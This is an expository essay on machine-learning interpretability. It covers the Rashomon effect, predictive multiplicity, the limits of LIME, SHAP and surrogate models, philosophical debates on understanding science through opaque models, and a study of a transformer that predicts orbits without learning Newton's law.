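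One of Breiman's main objections to data modelling was that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and he wrote that many of the resulting equations generally fit within 1 percent of the best one. In the three he gave as an illustration, only one variable appears in more than one equation. Standard tests of fit don't show which model is right. When he simulated data with seven variables and made the true relationship less and less linear, the tests did not reject a linear model until the departure was extreme. Algorithmic models have the same problem. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, and training produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

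Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes such ties more common. If the noise variance in the wheat example were 0.1 instead of 4, leaving out phosphorus would raise the error by 17 percent with unlimited data, and the false models would drop out of the set. Rudin contrasts noisy problems with recognising a chair in a photograph, where the correct answer doesn't depend on chance. She also argues that a large set probably contains some models simple enough to read.

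Predictions about people's lives tend to be noisy. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used a common dataset to predict how children's lives would turn out. The teams took widely different approaches, but their predictions were similar and only slightly better than those of a simple baseline model. The most accurate team would therefore have had little reason to think that its model best explained the children's outcomes.

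Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. Two loan models that are each wrong about three applicants in ten may be wrong about different applicants. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this predictive multiplicity. Even when two models make the same decision about an applicant, they may rely on different facts about her.

If several models are about equally accurate, whoever picks one also picks the explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of this freedom, called explanation hackability. To calculate it, an analyst finds the input that is among the most important in the largest share of near-best models, and subtracts that share from one. If income is among the most important inputs in 80 percent of the models, and no other input has a higher share, the score is 0.2. According to the paper, a score of 0 rules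 out manipulation, but that seems too strong, because income could be important in all the models while the importance of every other input still varied between them.

Explanations of two models can also differ when the models work the same way, because methods that score each input's contribution to a prediction make errors. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions against treating different scores as conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

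Studies that predict a person's sex from brain scans show how multiplicity can mislead scientists in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier that was 97 percent accurate, and concluded that male and female brains differ mainly in the scattered regions it relied on. Del Giudice objects that their method assumes only a few features matter, so it would tend to pick out a small set of regions even if the real differences were more widespread. Eliot and colleagues noticed that classifiers in different studies relied on different regions, and took this as a challenge to the idea that any fixed set of features separates male from female brains. Del Giudice replies that equally accurate models would often disagree like this even if the underlying differences were stable. He argues only that the classifiers don't support either conclusion, not that the conclusions are false.

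### Judging a model by both standards

Breiman himself thought that a model that predicts better generally gives more reliable information about nature, so he did not conclude that accuracy and explanation are separate. His evidence was records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an error rate of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, a standard data model, lowered this only to 17.4 percent, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. A regression with just those two was wrong 22.9 percent of the time, worse than assuming that everyone survives. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3 percent and identified variables 12 and 17 as important. Either variable alone gave an error rate of 14.3 percent.

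This is a good reason to distrust explanations from models that predict badly, but it is weaker evidence that accurate models explain. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and using both predicted no better than using one, so the forest can't show which of them matters. Breiman identifies them only by number, but if they are signs of a failing liver, they could predict death very well without causing it.

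Shmueli's position is compatible with Breiman's point. She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions, so a model can score high or low on each, and she wants researchers to report both. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, is wrong about how the planets move but accurate enough that sailors long navigated by it. Shmueli counts Darwin's theory of evolution as a scientific advance even though, in her view, nobody can test its predictive accuracy.

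Researchers who report both can also see how much they have left to explain. If an algorithm predicts far better than the best causal theory, the theory is probably missing something. If they predict about equally well, better theories may not add much. Researchers often can't make this comparison because they haven't tested their predictions. Among 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals, Shmueli and Koppius found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, and only seven of those had properly built or tested a predictive model.

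Other researchers want to go beyond reporting two scores. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) argued that social scientists should treat predictive accuracy and interpretability as complements when they evaluate explanations. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea by classifying research by how far it aims to estimate causal effects and how seriously it tests predictions. Much research does only one of these, and some does neither and only describes. The paper calls work that does both integrative modelling. The University of Pennsylvania's summary describes integrative modelling as using causal relationships to predict outcomes not yet seen, for example by testing models in a new domain. Daoud and Dubhashi similarly describe a third culture, alongside Breiman's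 two, that combines prediction and inference to estimate causal effects.

A test in a new domain can separate the two wheat models more clearly than a test on ordinary fields, where their errors differed by only 0.3 percent. Suppose farmers add five units of phosphorus to each field that has average amounts of both nutrients, which raises the average yield by 1.5 bushels. The nitrogen-only model predicts no change, so its average squared error is 6.25. The true model, trained on 1,000 ordinary fields, has an error of about 4.5.

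The test works only if the modeller has enough data. If she had trained the true model on 50 fields, its error on the fertilised ones would be about 14.5, because it would multiply a very unreliable phosphorus coefficient by five. The false model's error would still be 6.25, so it would again predict better.

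## What a surrogate trained to match a model can miss

Even a surrogate meant to explain a bank's network, and not its borrowers, can have high fidelity and still be wrong about which inputs the network relies on. The network's outputs for past applicants don't settle this, just as weather records from days when nobody disturbed the barometer didn't settle whether the needle or the air pressure mattered.

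### What LIME rewards

LIME explains one output at a time by fitting a small linear model to altered copies of the case. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case *x* as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *f* is the opaque model and *G* is the set of readable models the analyst will consider, such as all linear ones. The explanation is the *g* in *G* that minimizes the sum of the two terms.

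The first term measures mismatch:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each *z* is an altered copy of the case, and *z′* is the same copy in a form people can read, such as a list of the words that remain in an email. The squared difference between the two models' outputs is weighted by πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original. A copy at distance σ counts 37 percent as much as an exact copy, and one at distance 2σ counts 2 percent as much.

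The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if *g* uses at most K words and to infinity otherwise, which makes it a strict limit on length.

LIME favors short formulas whose outputs are close to those of the opaque model, *f*, for inputs near the case being explained. Its objective doesn't include real outcomes or how *f* computes its outputs. Two formulas with the same length and the same mismatch with *f* therefore get the same score, even if one uses an input that *f* depends on and the other uses an input that *f* ignores.

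Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the opaque model is far from linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear model that matches it, so they suggest reporting how good the match is. They also note that the readable form of the input can leave out what matters. LIME explains an image classifier by greying out patches of the picture, so it can't reveal that the classifier calls a photograph "retro" because the whole photograph is sepia-toned.

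A surrogate's settings also affect what it misses. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the opaque model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own, but that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important inputs. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that the surrogate can degenerate as the neighbourhood's width, σ, approaches zero, even though any smooth model should look more linear in a smaller neighbourhood.

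### A surrogate that names the wrong input

Suppose a bank's network receives each applicant's whole file but uses only the postcode. It gives every postcode a score, *s*, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across applicants, and outputs a repayment probability of 0.80 + 0.05*s*. Incomes average £40,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000, and their correlation with the postcode score is 0.99.

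An analyst wants a surrogate she can read. A formula with a separate weight for each of several thousand postcodes would be unreadable, so she leaves postcodes out and fits a straight line to the network's outputs using income. The best line is

repayment probability = 0.80 + 0.0495 × (income − 40,000) / 10,000

The surrogate's fidelity, measured by R², is the square of the correlation, or 0.99² = 0.98. Its predictions typically differ from the network's by only 0.7 percentage points. Yet anyone who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the network scores applicants by their income.

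Changing income alone exposes the mistake. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and lives in a postcode with a score of −1, the network and the surrogate both predict a 75 percent chance of repaying. If the analyst changes her income to £50,000 but not her postcode, the surrogate's prediction rises to 85 percent while the network's stays at 75. The surrogate is now off by 10 points, about 14 times its typical error. Fitting it to more past applicants would not have revealed this, because their incomes and postcodes would still have been correlated.

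The mistake happens only when the surrogate leaves out the postcode score. With both inputs available, least squares would put all the weight on the score and reproduce the network exactly. LIME would do nearly the same, because it varies the inputs separately. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) showed that an input the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But a readable surrogate usually has to leave out some inputs, and an analyst who doesn't yet understand the network can't be sure which ones are safe to drop.

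One of LIME's early successes also came from altering inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out cases. They used LIME to delete words and check the output, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

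Altered copies may be unrealistic, like the census records described earlier. They are still suitable if the bank wants to know whether income plays any part in the calculation. But they are a problem if it wants to know how the network treats actual applicants, because a surrogate that has to match the network on improbable applicants may match it less well on real ones.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss a rule that affects few people. If a network refuses all applicants from a small town, who make up 1 percent of the total, a surrogate without that rule can still match the network's decisions for 99 percent of applicants.

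### Equally good matches, different explanations

Two surrogates can match the same model about equally well and still explain it differently. Burger trained a random forest on census records and used LIME's fitting procedure to explain its outputs for 250 people, fitting surrogates to several kinds of altered copies of the records. Drawing a second set of copies by the same method changed the most heavily weighted input for 8 percent of people. Shuffling each input separately, which broke the relationships between inputs, changed it for 20 percent. The average squared difference between these surrogates' outputs and the forest's on nearby real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. LIME's own sampling method changed the top input for 90 percent of people, but those surrogates matched the forest much less well, with an average squared difference of 0.017.

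Burger notes that neither of two such explanations is necessarily wrong. If the forest's output depends on a combination of inputs, two linear models may each capture a different part of the pattern. But a person who receives only one explanation cannot know that the other would have fitted just as well.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with surrogates for engineering and social simulations. It proposes checking whether the explanations from different surrogates agree. This check can give a useful warning when they disagree, but agreement proves little if all the surrogates lack the same input. Any accurate surrogate for the postcode network that had income but not postcodes would identify income as an important input. *Surrogate Fidelity* similarly recommends that people who use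 one language model to explain another report how well the two models agree, both in their predictions and in which inputs matter.

Measuring faithfulness directly is hard because researchers define it differently. One definition might require the model's internal computation to use whatever the explanation cites. Another might require the model's score to drop when someone removes it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such criteria define different quantities, so better measurement would not make them agree. In the postcode example, an explanation citing income fails both tests, but an explanation of a more complicated model could pass one and fail the other.

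### Attributions that can't beat guessing

Many methods give each input an attribution, a number meant to be its share of the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular family of these methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reliably show how a model responds when an input changes. SHAP reveals the inputs' values one at a time and averages how much each one shifts the expected prediction over every possible order. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

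These methods are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for it and the model's average output over some reference cases, called the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Completeness guarantees a kind of perfect match, because the baseline average plus the attributions always equals the model's output. A model with only one input shows how little this settles. Suppose the baseline consists of two applicants, one earning £20,000 and one earning £60,000, and a third applicant, who earns £50,000, wants an explanation. Two models give these credit scores:

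| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 20 | 60 |
| £45,000 | 45 | 55 |
| £50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £55,000 | 55 | 45 |
| £60,000 | 60 | 20 |

Both models' scores average 40 across the baseline, and both give the applicant 50, so every complete method must attribute +10 to income in both. But this attribution doesn't show whether earning more would raise or lower her score. If she earned £5,000 more, her score would rise to 55 under model A and fall to 45 under model B.

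Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second assumption. Then, for any behaviour near the case and any number, some model has that behaviour and has that number as its attribution, because the parts of the model far from the case can be adjusted to produce it.

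Suppose a user has to decide from the attributions whether a model's output falls with income or rises with it. Call her rule's sensitivity the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it correctly identifies one. Call its specificity the lowest probability that it correctly identifies a rising one. The theorem then gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves this limit, with 0.5 for each. The limit also applies when the user wants to know whether the model responds to an input at all, for example whether a network that reads X-rays uses a watermark.

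This is a worst-case result, and the networks that training produces might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effects of changing the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images.

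The gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed, so Bilodeau and colleagues could prove that it works for small enough changes. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, measure associations rather than the effects of interventions. This warning is fair for interventions in the world, where a higher income may lead someone to move to another postcode, but too broad for interventions on the model's inputs.

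Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. The test would detect such a response more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The analyst with the postcode network needed only one query because she already had a specific claim to test.

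### Later results

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative results to other kinds of explanation. They start with the set of functions that the model could be, as far as the user knows. Learning the model's prediction for one case narrows this set, and an explanation may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if it also narrows the range of prediction patterns the model could produce on a random sample of cases.

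By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the gradient could be completely different a tiny distance away. It becomes informative if the user knows limits on the gradient's size and on how fast it can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when their depth has a known limit. The same is true of rules such as "if income is above £30,000, the model predicts repayment 95 percent of the time", although a rule without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth.

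Correlated inputs can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues prove this for functions that are constant on each square of a grid, when the two inputs are always equal. SHAP values depend partly on the model's outputs for input combinations that never occur, and those outputs could be almost anything without affecting any real prediction.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. Their proofs support this for a very weak sense of "useful", in which an explanation counts as informative if it rules out a few patterns in a tiny region. Because this standard is so low, the negative results are strong and the positive ones modest. However, the negative results assume that the user knows very little about the model. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to favor certain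 kinds of function when several fit the data. A user who knew a network's inductive bias could rule out many of the strange functions that the proofs rely on.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a limit on ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same across retraining must therefore be wrong about some of the models or leave the two inputs tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and they recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. This reduces reversals to below 1 percent and reports ties where inputs are interchangeable.

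That average doesn't explain why one particular network refused an applicant. If that network relies on her postcode, while others trained on the same data rely on income, a faithful explanation should differ between networks.

### Fidelity without the network's accuracy

A surrogate can also miss the pattern that made the network worth using. The insurance result described earlier comes from one of three experiments by Eshbaugh. As a check, he first generated outcomes from a wavy curve, x·sin(x), plus noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while the linear surrogate and a linear model fitted directly to the data both scored about zero. The surrogate's fidelity was also about zero, so in this case the fidelity score correctly showed that the surrogate had failed.

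On medical insurance data, the surrogate had a high fidelity of 0.92 but predicted real costs much less well than the network did. The 8 percent of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate missed could include much of the network's advantage over a linear model, such as an effect of body weight that appears only among smokers.

For the third experiment, Eshbaugh used California house prices. He trained the models on the middle 80 percent of homes by income, then tested them on that group and on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors here are root mean squared errors:

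| Test group | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80 percent | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10 percent | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for the middle and top groups, but the surrogate predicted worse than the network in the middle group and better in the top one. The network's nonlinear patterns presumably improved its predictions for homes like those in the training data and worsened them for richer areas. A fidelity score can't reflect this because it compares the surrogate's predictions with the network's, not with real prices. Equal scores also don't imply equally close agreement, since R² divides the disagreement by how much the network's predictions vary within each group.

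A surrogate meant to explain the network should copy its mistakes, so these results don't make the surrogate a bad explanation of the network. They matter to someone who wants to know why the network predicts well, or where it will stop predicting well, because both depend on real outcomes as well as on the network.

### Is the insurance gap too large?

On insurance costs, the surrogate also predicted worse than the direct linear model. Such a shortfall has an upper limit. Suppose we fit both by least squares with unlimited data and test them on cases from the same distribution. Let *m* be the true average cost for each kind of customer, *f* the network's prediction, and P the operation that finds a function's best linear approximation. The surrogate is then P*f*, and the direct linear model is P*m* because the noise around the average costs has no linear pattern.

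The direct model leaves no linear pattern in its errors. Any other linear model's average squared error is therefore larger by exactly the average squared difference between the two models. For the surrogate, this shortfall is

E[(Pm − Pf)²] = E[(P(m − f))²] ≤ E[(m − f)²]

The inequality holds because a function's best linear approximation never has a larger average square than the function itself. The right-hand side is the network's avoidable error, the part a perfect model would not make.

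Dividing by the variance of costs turns these errors into differences in R². The direct linear model scored 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67, so the surrogate's shortfall is 0.11. The network scored 0.87, which leaves 0.13 of the variance unexplained, including noise that no model could predict. If the ideal conditions held, at least 0.11 of that 0.13 would have to be avoidable, so the best possible model would score at least 0.98.

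The shortfall also equals the size of the linear pattern in the network's errors. If the modeller fitted a linear model to those errors and added its predictions to the network's, R² would rise by the same 0.11, from 0.87 to 0.98. It would be strange for such a simple correction to improve a network that much.

Other work on what appears to be the same data makes this even less likely. *Performance Evaluation of Regression Models in Predicting the Cost of Medical Insurance* (2023) reports an R² of 0.89 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Scores from different test samples are only roughly comparable, and a better model may exist. But if the best possible R² is near 0.89, the network's avoidable error is about 0.02, and that error can explain at most 0.02 of the gap. The rest would have to come from the finite sample or from how Eshbaugh fitted the models. He gives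 no margins of error for this dataset.

The insurance experiment is therefore weak evidence that a linear model trained to copy a network is much worse than one fitted to the data. It is better evidence that a surrogate can match a network closely and still lose much of its accuracy, which would happen even under ideal conditions. If the network had predicted the true average cost for every kind of customer, the variance of its predictions would be 0.87 of the variance of real costs. A surrogate that missed 8 percent of the variance in those predictions would have an R² 0.07 lower, at 0.80, close to the 0.78 of the linear model fitted directly to the data.

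The limit doesn't cast doubt on the California result for high-income homes, because those homes come from a different distribution than the training data. On those homes, the surrogate went from worse than the network to better than it, with almost no change in fidelity.

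## From an accurate model to an explanation of the world

Scientists often read an explanation of a network as a finding about the phenomenon that the network predicts, such as a disease or the motion of the planets. This inference needs its own justification, even if the explanation identifies exactly what the network relies on and the network predicts perfectly.

### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

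Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no degree of accuracy and faithfulness can justify the step. They call a model reliable if its predictions match real outcomes well enough for the scientists who use it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To judge whether a model is reliable, researchers compare its outputs with outcomes in the world.
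2. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither comparison uses information about the structure of the phenomenon, meaning the causes and mechanisms that produce the outcomes.
4. Models that work differently can produce identical outputs, so a model can match every outcome without working as the phenomenon does.
5. A reliable model and a faithful explanation of it therefore can't show by themselves how the phenomenon works, however good both are.

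Two computer programs described in the philosopher Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrate the fourth step. Both calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and always give the right answer. One counts down to 1 before multiplying anything, while the other keeps a running product (1, 2, 6, 24). If nature worked like the first program and a scientist's model worked like the second, her predictions would be perfect and her explanation of the model could be completely correct, but she would be wrong about how nature works.

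If her model happened to work as nature does, the explanation would be true of both the model and nature. Oh and Jin argue that she still wouldn't know it was true of nature. She would have had the same evidence (perfect predictions and a faithful explanation) if she had ended up with the other model, so her belief would be true only by luck.

This is convincing for claims about inner mechanisms, but less so for claims about what would happen if something changed, which Oh and Jin also count as structure. If a model correctly predicted wheat yields for every combination of nitrogen and phosphorus, including those farmers create with fertiliser, farmers could learn from it what adding each nutrient does. That is what Woodward wants from an explanation, and the model could provide it even if it only looked the yields up in a table, though farmers still wouldn't learn how phosphorus makes wheat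 grow. Oh and Jin could accept this, because they treat interventions as outside evidence and not as part of reliability. In practice, scientists rarely test a model on more than a few interventions.

### When more test data can't help

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images. But saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that the networks relied partly on the images' edges and on the markers that distinguish left from right. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half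 their performance.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but Oh and Jin point out that it would not expose every shortcut. Patient positioning had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If the same were true of every group of patients anyone could test, a network that relied on positioning would make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease, so test scores could not distinguish them.

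A single sick patient X-rayed in the position typical of healthy patients would settle the question, but no such patient ever appears in this scenario. Researchers would have to edit signs of disease into an image without changing the patient's position, or find a ward where staff X-ray everyone in the same position. To do either, they would already need to know something about the disease or hospital practice.

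A faithful explanation is still useful here. A saliency map, unlike a test score, could show a radiologist that a network relied on posture, and her medical knowledge would make her suspicious.

### Possible explanations and actual ones

Sullivan is more hopeful about opaque models. She distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which show how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which show how it does.

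The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation gives a how-possibly explanation. It has two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30 percent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After several rounds the board is segregated, so mild preferences about neighbours could segregate a city without any institutional racism. The model doesn't show that they actually do, and many years passed before researchers found some limited evidence that they do.

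Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because nothing yet links the mechanism in the model to the one in the world. She argues that link uncertainty, not opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a machine-learning model, unless people know nothing about the model except its inputs and outputs. She supports this by comparing three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

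The first, Deep Patient, uses patients' records to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes. Its developers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients, and it was 15 percent more accurate than earlier methods. Yet it had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test did not single out the people at risk. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can suggest hypotheses about why people fall ill, which clinical trials or long-term studies could test.

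The second network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so link uncertainty is much lower. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help explain why a doctor should biopsy a particular mole.

The third model was shown five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, all from dating websites, and identified which was which for 91 percent of male pairs and 83 percent of female pairs. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and facial features. But the model relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

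The comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ in how much they help people understand the world, but not that opacity is harmless. In the melanoma case, most of the understanding comes from dermatology, and doctors would still have it without the network. If the network had discovered a new visual sign of cancer, they would need to find out what the sign was before they could study it. Sullivan accepts that people need a general idea of what a model relies on, and she thinks saliency maps can often provide it. So explanations of the model are still important on her view, because scientists can use them to identify which link to test.

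Oh and Jin agree with her that explaining a phenomenon with a model requires evidence from outside the model. They go further and argue that even a how-possibly explanation needs some, since a faithful description of a network isn't enough to distinguish features of the phenomenon from accidents of the training data. They leave open what evidence would be good enough for a how-actually explanation.

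Other philosophers think Sullivan credits these models with too much. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, describes three ways scientists can use a network to understand the world. They can explain how the network makes its predictions and adopt its method themselves. They can build a separate, explanatory model that matches its predictions. Or they can learn directly from the predictions, as Sullivan proposes. Boge thinks learning directly from the predictions usually gives only a weaker kind of understanding, in which people grasp how parts of a subject are connected without being able to explain why.

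Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified what scientists don't know. Machine-learning models, unlike Schelling's checkerboard, start from real data, so there is already evidence that the relationships they find exist. Scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind those relationships, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. Deep Patient fits this account well, since its tests show that medical records predict schizophrenia, but not why. Jensen therefore compares such models to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern accurately without giving its mechanism.

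### What reliability can justify

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works. On this view, called computational reliabilism, it is enough for the algorithm to be reliable, meaning it tends to produce true outputs. Evidence of reliability comes from what he calls reliability indicators, such as technical tests, sound scientific practice in building and using the algorithm, and scrutiny by other experts.

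High accuracy alone doesn't satisfy Durán. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted from everyone else. Its AUC, a standard measure, was 0.954, which means that if it compared a random photograph from each group, it would give the wanted or convicted person the higher "criminal" score about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that anyone could be justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial features.

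A reliabilist could reply to Oh and Jin that some knowledge requires only that a model match the outcomes, whatever mechanism it uses. Oh and Jin agree when the claim is a prediction. A doctor may be justified in believing a reliable network's diagnosis without knowing how the network reached it. But the network outputs only a diagnosis, so its reliability doesn't support a claim about how the disease works. Durán's account is consistent with this because it concerns belief in outputs.

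His definition of reliability also reintroduces the need for outside knowledge. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), he defined reliability by how often an algorithm succeeds. He now prefers to define it as a propensity to succeed over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever occur. By that definition, an X-ray network that relied on positioning would be unreliable if the range included sick patients in the position typical of healthy ones. No record of past successes could reveal this, so researchers would have to work it out from their knowledge of medicine.

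### A network that predicts orbits

Scientists seldom know the true mechanism behind the data they are modelling, so they can't easily check whether an accurate network has learned it. Planetary motion is an exception. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's laws from more general laws of motion and gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

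They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote each system as a sequence of coordinates. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next coordinates. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

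Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the transformer, which means they trained it further on a new task, to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the transformer's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include the distance at all, and none included both masses.

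As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler method, which predicts the force in a new case from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions are good. But the simpler method had a large advantage because the transformer received only coordinates and had to infer everything else.

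Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so a simpler interpretation may be that they don't follow any short formula and the regression fitted different accidental patterns in each sample. Either way, the network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable representation of the force that produces them.

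### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It tests whether a network trained on orbits relies on masses, positions and velocities when it learns a new task from a few examples, as it should if training has led it to represent solar systems by those quantities.

The method is easiest to follow in one of their simpler settings, where a walker moves along a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each sequence lists steps to the right, steps to the left and pauses. Having trained a network to predict the next step, the researchers proceed as follows:

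1. They specify a world model to test for, which determines when two inputs share the same state. Here, the state is the walker's current position. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, pause" share a state because both end at position 2.
2. They give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences by where they end. They do this 100 times with new random labels, which produces 100 small datasets.
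3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. They have every copy predict labels for the same set of new sequences.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of sequences. If the network relies on position, two sequences that end in the same place should always get the same label. Two that end in different places should get the same label only about half the time, since the labels are random.

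With four copies, the predictions might look like this:

| Sequence | Ends at | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, pause | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two sequences should get the same label from every copy, but copy 3 gives them different labels. The first and third get the same label from two of the four copies, as they should.

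Vafa and colleagues used a graded version of the test for orbits, which don't fall into a few distinct states. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets in which each output was a weighted sum of the quantities that make up the state. They then checked whether it made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The transformer often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

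They found something similar with networks trained on Othello, a board game. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a network that only has to predict moves can do well without reliably telling such boards apart. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

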